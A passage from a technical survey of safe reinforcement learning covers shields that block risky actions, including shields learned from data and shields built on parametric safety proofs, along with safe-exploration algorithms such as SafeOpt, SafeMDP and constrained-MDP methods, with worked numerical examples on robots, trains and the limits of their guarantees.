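| built from records in advance | 0.050 | 85% | 0.200 | 66% |
| built between episodes | 0.047 | 84% | 0.160 | 54% |

The fixed allowance let every choice through and broke both limits. The shields built from records stayed within both limits, allowed many more choices than the strictest shield, and handled at least 700 decisions per second. These shields require exact transition probabilities for the whole model.

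### Computing a shield during the run

A tool that computes a shield in advance has to score every action in every state. Pranger and Könighofer's tool, TempestPy, lists the states one by one, which restricts it to small models. It also needs a model to start from, and they regard building one as the main remaining obstacle for users.

Könighofer and colleagues avoid the full list by scoring only the situations that the agent may soon meet. Their method suits agents that make decisions at intervals, such as a service robot that chooses a direction at the end of each corridor. While the robot travels down a corridor, the shield builds a small MDP for each action available at the next junction. Each MDP covers the next *k* steps, including every possible movement of nearby agents. Model checking computes the lowest achievable risk after each action, and the shield blocks actions that are too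 much riskier than the safest one.

The shield's computing time has no upper limit, so the robot must be able to wait at the junction until the shield finishes. The shield also checks only *k* steps ahead, so it may let the robot enter a place where every action is dangerous.

Brorholt and colleagues measured how the length of the lookahead affects safety and reward. In one simulated task, an agent collects rewards close to a gravity well. Lengthening the lookahead from 6 to 200 steps cut the share of unsafe episodes from 47.1% to 1.5%, but reduced the average reward from 24.6 to 1.2. In another task, the agent chooses between a safe road and a riskier one with a higher reward, each 100 steps long. With a lookahead of 75 steps or less, the agent took the risky road and 40.1% of episodes were unsafe, while no episodes were unsafe with a lookahead of 100 steps or more.

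### Learning the probabilities

All these shields need transition probabilities, which are typically unknown in reinforcement learning applications. Brorholt and colleagues assume that engineers know which transitions are possible but not how likely each one is. Their algorithm counts transitions as the agent trains. Every 1,000 episodes, it turns the counts into an interval MDP and computes a new shield from it.

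A robust shield scores each action using the worst-case probabilities in the intervals, while an optimistic shield uses the best-case ones. If an action's risk lies between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%, the robust shield blocks it and the optimistic shield allows it. By default, the experiments used linearly updating intervals, which are not guaranteed to contain the true probabilities, so even the robust shield may overestimate how safe an action is.

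A robust shield can also block an action because there is too little data about it, which then prevents the agent from collecting more. With the wide ranges given earlier for the two-square floor, the robust scores on the second square are 0.944 for "fast" and 0.937 for "slow", although "slow" is safer according to the point estimates. For θ = 0.06, the shield would block "slow", and the agent would collect no more data about it. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let the agent ignore the shield in 5% of its steps and pick any action at random. This helped the agent find better routes in some tasks, but the shield gives no protection during the random steps.

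They tested five tasks with θ = 0.05 and repeated each experiment 100 times. Near the gravity well, the final policies compared as follows:

| Shield | Unsafe episodes | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| none | 99.2% | 30.4 |
| computed from the true probabilities | 4.5% | 19.9 |
| learned, robust | 3.9% | 8.3 |

The learned shield made the agent safe but greatly reduced its reward. It did less well in an aircraft collision-avoidance task, where 8.3% of episodes were unsafe. The shield mostly fell back on step 2 of the rule in that task, because learning how the other aircraft moves takes a lot of data. The agent settled early on an imperfect route. That route then looked safer than the alternatives simply because the agent had explored it more, so the robust shield kept the agent on it. Optimistic shields gave the agent more freedom to explore other routes.

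### A proof with open parameters

In *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) do the difficult part of the proof once, before the system runs. An expert writes a model with unknown parameters and a set of rules for the controller that refer only to bounds on those parameters. The expert then uses the program KeYmaera X to prove that the rules keep the system safe whenever the bounds are correct. During operation, measurements tighten the bounds, so the shield becomes less restrictive without a new proof.

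One of their examples is a train that has to stop before a given point. From speed *v*, braking at a constant rate *b* takes *v*²/(2*b*) metres. The policy requests an acceleration, but the actual acceleration is an unknown multiple of the request plus an unknown offset. Suppose the strongest braking it can request is 1 m/s². If the multiple is at least 0.8 and the offset at most 0.1 m/s², the shield can count on 0.8 · 1 − 0.1 = 0.7 m/s². If measurements later narrow these bounds to 0.95 and 0.02, it can count on 0.93 m/s². At 20 m/s, the stopping distances are:

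| Braking | Rate | Stopping distance |
|---|---|---|
| nominal | 1.0 m/s² | 200 m |
| proved at first | 0.7 m/s² | 286 m |
| proved later | 0.93 m/s² | 215 m |

The shield must also account for the time until its next decision. Suppose decisions are one second apart and the policy selects an action that accelerates the train by at most 0.5 m/s². The train can then cover up to 20.25 m and reach 20.5 m/s before it can start to brake. Including this distance, it needs about 320 m to stop under the early bounds and 246 m under the later ones. If 300 m of track is left, the shield replaces the action with full braking under the early bounds but allows it under the later ones.

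Because measurements are noisy, each new bound has a small chance of being wrong. The engineers limit the total probability of such errors with a "safety budget", and every update uses part of it. In a simplified version, the train measures its full braking rate directly, with an error whose standard deviation is 0.1 m/s², and each update is allowed a one-in-ten-million chance of being wrong. The bound must then be 0.52 m/s² below a single measurement, but only 0.052 m/s² below the average of 100. If the true rate is 0.98 m/s², 100 measurements typically give a lower bound of about 0.93 m/s².

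The resulting theorem has no time limit. If the model is right and the initial bounds hold, the probability that the train ever passes the stopping point is at most the budget. In the terms used earlier, ρ is 1 and δ is the budget. The statistics are valid only if the program that selects measurements cannot see their values and no measurement is used in more than one control cycle. Otherwise, the program could pick lucky readings and "prove" that the brakes are stronger than they are.

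Feng and colleagues tested the approach on four tasks. A train carries goods back and forth over a hill, another train meets a new track in each episode, a robot with a lamp looks for a bridge at night, and an aircraft avoids an intruder that may or may not be following the collision-avoidance rules. The table gives average rewards after training, and the crashes of unshielded agents during training:

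| Task | Unshielded: crashes | Unshielded: reward | Shield with fixed bounds: reward | Shield with updated bounds: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on a hill | 111 | 8.3 | 5.5 | 7.0 |
| Train on varied, rougher tracks | 103 | 10.0 | 5.8 | 9.1 |
| Robot and bridge | 326 | 3.9 | −5.0 | 4.2 |
| Aircraft | 987 | 6.7 | 4.5 | 6.6 |

No shielded agent crashed during or after training. Updating the bounds recovered most of the reward lost with the fixed shield. Without these updates, the robot could not cross the river at all, because only an observation of the bridge can make a crossing provably safe. Shielding took at most 15% of the training time.

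The four tasks required 32 proofs. KeYmaera X found 27 of them automatically or with trivial help, and an experienced user could complete each of the others in under an hour. This work is taking even less effort now that AI writes machine-checked proofs at low cost, as Anthropic reported for software libraries in October 2026, but the model of the environment must still come from elsewhere.

### What "adaptive" means

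Several of these shields are described as adaptive or as suitable for changing environments. In each case something gets updated, but something else has to stay the same:

| Shield | What it updates | What has to stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Könighofer and colleagues | the model of the next *k* steps | the rules by which all agents move |
| Heck and colleagues, built between episodes | the list of permitted choices | every transition probability |
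| Brorholt and colleagues | the intervals | the true probabilities |
| Feng and colleagues | the bounds on unknown parameters | the parameters, within an episode or throughout |

Brorholt and colleagues explicitly assume a static environment. They describe Feng and colleagues' shield as adapting to changes in the environment, but it adapts only to changes between episodes, when it discards its bounds and starts again. In the hill task, the environment never changes and the shield keeps its bounds throughout.

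Brake wear can make a learned bound unsafe. Suppose the shield has learned a lower bound of 0.93 m/s² on the train's braking rate, and wear then reduces the true rate to 0.80. From 20 m/s the train now needs 250 m to stop, but the shield still assumes 215 m. If the train starts to brake 215 m before the stopping point, it passes that point at about 7.5 m/s, or 27 km/h. New measurements would reveal the weaker braking, but the algorithm replaces a bound only with a tighter one, so they would have no effect. The original bound of 0.7 would still have been correct, but the shield lost the margin that would have covered the wear when it learned the tighter bound.

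The interval shield of Brorholt and colleagues would do somewhat better, because new counts can move its intervals in either direction. But the old data would make the intervals adjust slowly, as in the earlier example of the jump in the fall probability, and meanwhile the shield would allow actions that had become too risky.

*Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* presents a shield that reacts faster. The shield predicts the next state as a weighted sum of functions that a neural network learned beforehand, and recalculates the weights from observed transitions as the agent moves. It scores each of several candidate actions by predicting the distance to the nearest hazard and subtracting a safety margin, which adaptive conformal prediction sets from recent prediction errors. The shield then picks at random among the best-scoring actions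 with positive scores, or takes the highest-scoring action if no score is positive.

In the experiments, gravity, mass, friction and other properties of the simulated robots' environments changed between episodes, sometimes to values well outside the training range. Combined with a training method that penalises risky actions, the shield kept violations rare while achieving competitive reward, and it increased computing time per episode by 5% to 45%. But the hidden properties stayed constant within each episode, so the experiments did not test wear during a run. If the brakes weakened during a run, the margin would probably widen, but only after some predictions had failed. The theorem about the average rate of unsafe steps assumes that the margin is already wide enough with probability 1 − δ, which is doubtful just after a change.

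Engineers who expect wear can let the bounds loosen again over time. Feng and colleagues do something similar with distance in another version of their train example, where the slope of the track is unknown but its effect on the train can change only by a limited amount per metre. A bound measured at one place therefore loosens steadily as the train moves on, until a new measurement tightens it.

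The same construction could use days instead of metres. If braking can weaken by at most 0.001 m/s² a day, a proved braking rate of 0.93 m/s² falls to 0.90 after 30 days without a new measurement, and the stopping distance from 20 m/s grows from 215 to 222 m. Any limit on drift has to come from outside the data, and this one would come from knowledge of the brakes.

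## Safe exploration: bounds on harm while the policy is still learning

A shield can protect an agent during training, but it needs a model of the environment. An agent without a model has to learn which actions are dangerous by trying them. Safe exploration means keeping these trials within a safety limit while the agent learns.

Safe exploration can mean three different guarantees. The strictest is that the agent stays within the safety limit at every step of learning, with confidence 1 − δ. A weaker one bounds the total number or size of violations over *T* steps, often in proportion to √*T*. The third bounds the harm in each episode, averaged over the environment's randomness.

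A bound of √*T* on violations after *T* steps allows 100 violations in 10,000 steps and 1,000 in a million. The share of unsafe steps shrinks from 1% to 0.1%, but their number keeps growing. A growing number may be acceptable if each violation is a battery getting slightly too warm, but not if it is a fall that destroys the robot. A limit of 0.04 on the expected number of falls per crossing allows about 400 falls in 10,000 crossings. If every failed run counts as 1 toward this limit, the limit is the same as a reach-avoid threshold ρ of 0.96, applied to every policy the agent uses while it learns.

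### Growing a safe set from a safe start

*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced SafeOpt, an algorithm that tunes a system by trying one setting at a time. It searches for the setting *x* with the highest value *f*(*x*), where the function *f* is unknown, but every setting it tries must have a value of at least *h*.

SafeOpt predicts the values of untried settings with a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over functions. Its kernel specifies how closely the values at two settings are related, usually more closely the nearer they are. After some measurements, the process gives each setting an estimate μ and a standard deviation σ. The confidence interval at trial *t* is

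μₜ₋₁(*x*) ± √βₜ · σₜ₋₁(*x*), with βₜ = 2*R* + 300γₜ log³(*t*/δ).

Here *R* is an assumed limit on how rough *f* is (formally, on its squared norm in a space of functions that the kernel defines), and γₜ is the most information that *t* measurements can give about *f*. If *f* satisfies this limit and the noise is bounded with mean zero, then with probability at least 1 − δ the intervals are correct for all settings and trials at once.

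The algorithm starts from settings that engineers know to be safe. It also needs a Lipschitz constant *L* for *f*. A new setting *x*′ joins the safe set if some setting *x* already in it has a lower bound ℓₜ(*x*) high enough that

ℓₜ(*x*) − *L* · |*x* − *x*′| ≥ *h*.

Suppose a robot is learning how fast it can take a corner. Its spare grip must stay at or above 0, and 1.0 m/s is known to be safe. Let √β = 6 and *L* = 2, which means an extra 0.1 m/s reduces spare grip by at most 0.2.

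1. Measurements at 1.0 m/s give an estimate of 0.90 with a standard deviation of 0.05. The lower bound is 0.90 − 6 · 0.05 = 0.60.
2. Spare grip therefore cannot run out within 0.60/2 = 0.30 m/s, and the safe set grows to 1.3 m/s.
3. Measurements at 1.3 m/s give 0.50, again with a standard deviation of 0.05. The lower bound there is 0.20, which extends the set to 1.4 m/s.
4. Further measurements at 1.3 m/s halve the standard deviation. The lower bound rises to 0.35 and the set reaches 1.475 m/s.

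SafeOpt considers the settings that might be the best and those that might enlarge the safe set, and tries the most uncertain of them. It cannot cross an unsafe range to reach safe settings on the other side. If the robot wobbles dangerously between 1.6 and 1.8 m/s but is stable at 2.0, SafeOpt will never try 2.0. The theorem therefore compares SafeOpt only with the best setting it can reach safely. With probability at least 1 − δ, every trial is safe and the algorithm comes within a chosen ε of that setting after finitely many trials. Since δ covers the whole run, it does not grow with the number of trials.

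The original experiments used random functions and recorded data. In one, SafeOpt recommended films from a set of 1,682 and had to avoid any the user had rated below the overall average. It rarely broke this rule, while a standard algorithm without a safe set soon did. Another experiment used muscle responses to electrical stimulation in rats with spinal injuries, and the results were similar.

### Being able to return

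SafeOpt can try any safe setting at any time, but a rover has to drive to a place before it can measure anything there. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) adapts the method to this case. Its algorithm, SafeMDP, adds a state to the safe set only if the state passes the test above, the rover can reach it in one step from the current set, and the rover can get back through safe states.

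The return condition matters because a move can be safe in one direction and unsafe in the other. In the paper's test on terrain data from Mars, the rover may not climb slopes steeper than 25 degrees, a rise of about 0.47 m per metre, so it can drive down a 0.6 m step but not back up. It could therefore get trapped in a hollow surrounded by such steps, even if every state in the hollow is safe. The rover soon got stuck without the return condition, and it attempted an unsafe climb without the safety condition. With both, it explored over 80% of the safely reachable area in 525 iterations and attempted no unsafe move.

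That test used much narrower intervals than the proof does. Both extend √β standard deviations on either side of the estimate. In the proof, √β is at least 390 for ten measurements, δ = 0.05 and noise a tenth as large as the prior standard deviation. Turchetta and colleagues fixed β at 2 in the test, which gives only 1.4 standard deviations. A normally distributed value falls below such an interval about 8% of the time, so the test shows that the method can work in practice, but not with the confidence level that was proven.

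SafeMDP also assumes that the rover knows exactly where each action leads and that only the terrain is unknown. The slippery floor violates this assumption. In *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (2017), Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues instead learn the dynamics with a Gaussian process. They use a Lyapunov function to prove that the policy is stable within a region of states, and show that an agent can safely collect data there and enlarge the region. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) also requires an initial safe set. It proves that an uncertain nonlinear system can stay within its limits at all times while it explores, and bounds the total exploration time.

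### A cheaper estimate

Updating a Gaussian process takes time proportional to the cube of the number of measurements. Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, replace it with a weighted average of nearby measurements. Each new measurement changes only a few stored sums, so an update takes the same time however much data the agent has. If all measurements within a distance λ count equally, the error after *n* of them is at most

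*L*λ + (*s*/*n*) · √(1 + *n*) · √(2 ln(2|*S*|√(1 + *n*)/δ)),

where *s* measures the size of the noise and |*S*| is the number of states. With the paper's settings for a grid of 400 states (*L* = 0.08, λ = 1, *s* = 0.04, δ = 0.05), the bound is 0.142 after 10 measurements, 0.100 after 100 and 0.086 after 1,000. It never drops below 0.08, because the measurements come from neighbouring states as well, whose values may differ by that much.

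As with SafeMDP, the agent must know the transitions and have a way back, and the guarantee of no violations holds with confidence 1 − δ. On a 40-by-40 grid of Martian terrain, the new method took 0.79 seconds to explore and caused no violations. SNO-MDP, an earlier method based on Gaussian processes, took 10.73 seconds and caused one. The new method is much faster but needs more measurements, and a single violation is weak evidence that it is safer.

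### Limits on expected cost

A constrained MDP is an MDP with a cost function in addition to its rewards. The objective is to

maximise *J*_r(π) subject to *J*_c(π) ≤ *d*,

where *J*_r(π) and *J*_c(π) are the expected total reward and cost of an episode under the policy π, and *d* is the limit. Suppose the two-square robot earns more for a quick crossing, a fall costs 1 and *d* is 0.04. Always going fast has a cost of 0.043 and breaks the limit. Going fast on the first square and slowly on the second costs 0.038, which is permitted, and it is quicker than going slowly throughout. With known probabilities this is a routine calculation. A learner has to stay below the limit before it knows them.

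Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, guarantee this for every episode with high probability. Their algorithm, SBSRL, works with continuous states and unknown dynamics:

1. Draw a number of possible dynamics at random from a Gaussian process.
2. Look for the policy with the highest reward that stays below the cost limit, minus a margin, under every one of them. The policy must also visit enough uncertain states to be informative.
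3. Run it for one episode, then use the data to trim the sampled dynamics.
4. Repeat until no permitted policy would be informative enough, then keep the best permitted one.

The proof requires at least one sample to be close to the true dynamics. If a random sample has a 5% chance of being close enough in one state variable, its chance in two variables is 0.05² = 0.0025. A 95% chance of drawing at least one good sample then requires about 1,200 draws for two variables and about 480,000 for four. The margin also grows with the square of the episode length. Vignola and colleagues report that far fewer samples are enough in practice.

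In simulations of a pendulum and a pole on a cart, SBSRL stayed within the limit in every episode, while a version that used only the average model broke it. SBSRL was also used to train a real remote-controlled car, which makes 60 decisions a second, to drive around an obstacle. The car improved on its starting policy and stayed within its limit. This experiment used a group of neural networks in place of the Gaussian process, so the theorem does not cover it. The theorem also requires a policy that is safe under all the dynamics considered possible at the start.

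### Regret and total violation

Other work on constrained MDPs lets the learner exceed the limit but bounds the total excess. It usually also bounds regret, the reward lost compared with the best permitted policy. For a fixed environment, *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) gives regret bounds that contain a term of order √(*SAH*³*K*), for *S* states, *A* actions, *H* steps per episode and *K* episodes.

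The total violation depends on whether safe episodes can offset unsafe ones. Suppose the limit is 0.04 falls per crossing, and the robot's policies have a risk of 0.08 for 500 crossings and then 0 for another 500. The total is zero with offsetting and 500 · 0.04 = 20 without it. The second measure, called positive violation, is more relevant when the damage is irreversible.

### A safe set that shrinks

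SafeOpt's safe set can only grow, because the algorithm keeps the overlap of all the confidence intervals it has computed so far. A setting once judged safe stays in the set even if conditions change. For example, a robot that has learned it can safely take a corner at 1.3 m/s will still treat that speed as safe after the floor gets wet.

Li, Zagorowska and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Time-Varying Optimization based on Gaussian Processes with Spatio-Temporal Kernel*, change this in two ways. Their algorithm, TVSafeOpt, makes time an input to the kernel, so an old measurement counts for less. For a safety function in one of their experiments, the relation between two measurements at the same setting fades with a length scale of 15 steps. Starting from a standard deviation of 1, a single precise measurement then has the following effect:

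| Age of the measurement | Correlation with the present value | Standard deviation now |
|---|---|---|
| 0 steps | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| 5 steps | 0.95 | 0.32 |
| 15 steps | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| 30 steps | 0.14 | 0.99 |

After 30 steps, the agent knows almost as little as if it had never measured.

The algorithm also uses a known limit on how much the safety value can change per step. It widens each old interval by that amount before combining it with the new one, and subtracts one more step's change when it tests whether a setting is safe. Suppose the corner can lose at most 0.05 of spare grip per hour, and the robot relies only on its lower bound of 0.60 at 1.0 m/s. Its highest permitted speed is 1.275 m/s at first, 1.15 after five hours and 1.0 after eleven. After twelve hours the safe set is empty. New measurements can stop the decline if the floor has not changed.

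With probability at least 1 − δ, every setting in the set is safe at every step, if the limit on change and the other assumptions are right. The guarantee of finding a nearly optimal setting applies only once the problem stops changing.

In one simulation, the starting setting became unsafe. TVSafeOpt removed it from the safe set, while SafeOpt kept it. In a simulated station with three gas compressors, TVSafeOpt's safe sets still contained some unsafe settings, but 73.9% fewer than SafeOpt's. They also covered 40.0% less of the truly safe region, and TVSafeOpt's cumulative regret was 74.9% higher.

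When the set is empty, the algorithm stops, but a compressor station that has to meet demand may have no safe way to stop. A rover also cannot jump from one state to another. If sand drifts across the terrain, the rover's current position or its only way back may drop out of the safe set. SafeMDP's proof that the rover can return assumes that this set never shrinks. To keep the guarantee, the rover would have to allow for all the change that could happen during its return. If slopes could steepen by 0.05 m per metre every hour, a six-hour return route would need a margin of 0.30 m per metre, more than half of the 0.47 that the rover may climb.

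### A variation budget for constrained MDPs

*Provably Efficient Model-Free Algorithms for Non-stationary CMDPs* (Wei, Ghosh and colleagues, 2023) applies the variation budget to constrained MDPs. Its budget *B* sums the changes in rewards, safety values and transition probabilities over every step of every episode. Its algorithm for finite models divides the *K* episodes into blocks of *K*^(3/5)/*B*^(2/3) episodes and discards what it has learned after each block. With 100,000 episodes and a budget of 8, a block has 250 episodes.

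If the algorithm knows the budget, its regret is at most of order

*H*⁴ · √(*SA*) · *B*^(1/3) · *K*^(4/5),

up to logarithmic factors. As before, *S*, *A*, *H* and *K* are the numbers of states, actions, steps per episode and episodes. The total violation is zero for large enough *K*.

Regret can never exceed *HK* if rewards lie between 0 and 1, so a bound above *HK* is uninformative. With the other quantities fixed, the bound becomes uninformative once *B* grows as fast as *K*^(3/5), which is 1,000 for 100,000 episodes. This always happens eventually if the floor keeps changing at a constant rate, because its budget grows in proportion to *K*. If the transition probabilities change by 0.01 between episodes at each of four steps, *B* is 0.04*K* and exceeds *K*^(3/5) after about 3,000 episodes. For a version that is not given the budget, *K*^(8/9) replaces *K*^(4/5), and the bound becomes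 uninformative once *B* grows as fast as *K*^(1/3).

The constant factors weaken the bound further. For the two-square robot with four states, two actions, four steps and a budget of 1, the bound falls below *HK* only after about 190 billion episodes, even if every hidden factor is 1.

The zero-violation result is also weaker than it sounds, because Wei and colleagues let safe episodes offset unsafe ones. Their algorithm aims for a stricter limit than required so that later episodes make up for early excesses. This works only if some policy beats the required limit by a known amount. If the robot must reach the goal within four steps with probability 0.90, always going fast beats the requirement by 0.055, and the theorem then requires more than 10⁵⁰ episodes. No robot will make that many crossings, so the result is best read as a statement about growth rates.

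Lower bounds limit how far better algorithms can reduce these numbers. *Learning to Optimize under Non-Stationarity* (2018) proves that for linear bandits, a simpler problem in which actions do not change the state, worst-case regret over *T* rounds is at least of order *B*^(1/3)*T*^(2/3). If the budget *B* grows in proportion to *T*, so does the regret. *Bandits in Flux* (2026) points out that lower bounds on regret carry over to problems with constraints, because the unconstrained problem is a special case.

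Some bounds do not let safe steps offset violations. *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* (2026) describes an earlier algorithm whose regret and positive violation are of order √*T* + *C*, where *T* is the number of steps and *C* measures how much the rewards and constraints change. *Learning Constrained Markov Decision Processes With Non-stationary Rewards and Constraints* (2024) derives a violation bound with the same two kinds of term. Ignoring constants, 10,000 steps with *C* = 100 allow a total violation of 200, and with *C* = 10,000 the bound guarantees nothing. The 2026 paper identifies as a weakness that changes in the rewards alone can make the bound useless, and aims for bounds that depend only on changes in the constraints.

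### Assumptions that are hard to check

To guarantee no violations, the agent has to know how smooth the unknown function is before it explores. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, argue that engineers can rarely derive the roughness limit *R* from what they know about a system. They also found that every implementation of SafeOpt they knew of used rules of thumb for the intervals, which voids the guarantee. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) reports experiments in which these problems led to unsafe trials, and *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) mentions violations caused by badly chosen Gaussian process settings.

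A tighter formula that Fiedler and colleagues recommend makes the proven intervals usable, although they still depend on the assumed norm. For a norm of 2, it gives intervals of about six standard deviations, instead of at least 390, when the ten measurements from the earlier case are all at one setting.

*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) estimates the norm from data. The researchers generate random functions that fit the measurements so far and set a limit at or above most of these functions' norms. With 130 random functions, they are 99% confident that the limit is high enough with probability 0.95. The method worked on a real inverted pendulum. However, the proof assumes that the true function's norm comes from the same distribution as the random functions' norms, which is no easier to check than the original assumption.

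Fiedler and colleagues prefer a safety proof that relies on the Lipschitz constant instead of the norm. *Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control* (2025) applies this approach to tuning a car's controller and aims for a guarantee with no δ. If the measurements are noisy, this guarantee requires a hard limit on the noise. Noise assumptions can also fail without being noticed. If a grip sensor always reads 0.1 too high, more measurements narrow the algorithm's uncertainty around the wrong value.

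A Lipschitz constant is probably the easiest of these assumptions to defend, because physics often limits how quickly grip or slope can change. But measurements alone cannot establish it, since a sharp dip may lie between any two of them. Even Murali and colleagues, whose method makes few other assumptions, reused the constant from their artificial grid for the Martian terrain. If the true constant in the corner example is 4 instead of 2, the robot will treat 1.3 m/s as safe when its spare grip there could be as low as −0.6. Assuming 4 avoids this error but limits the first expansion to 1.15 m/s.
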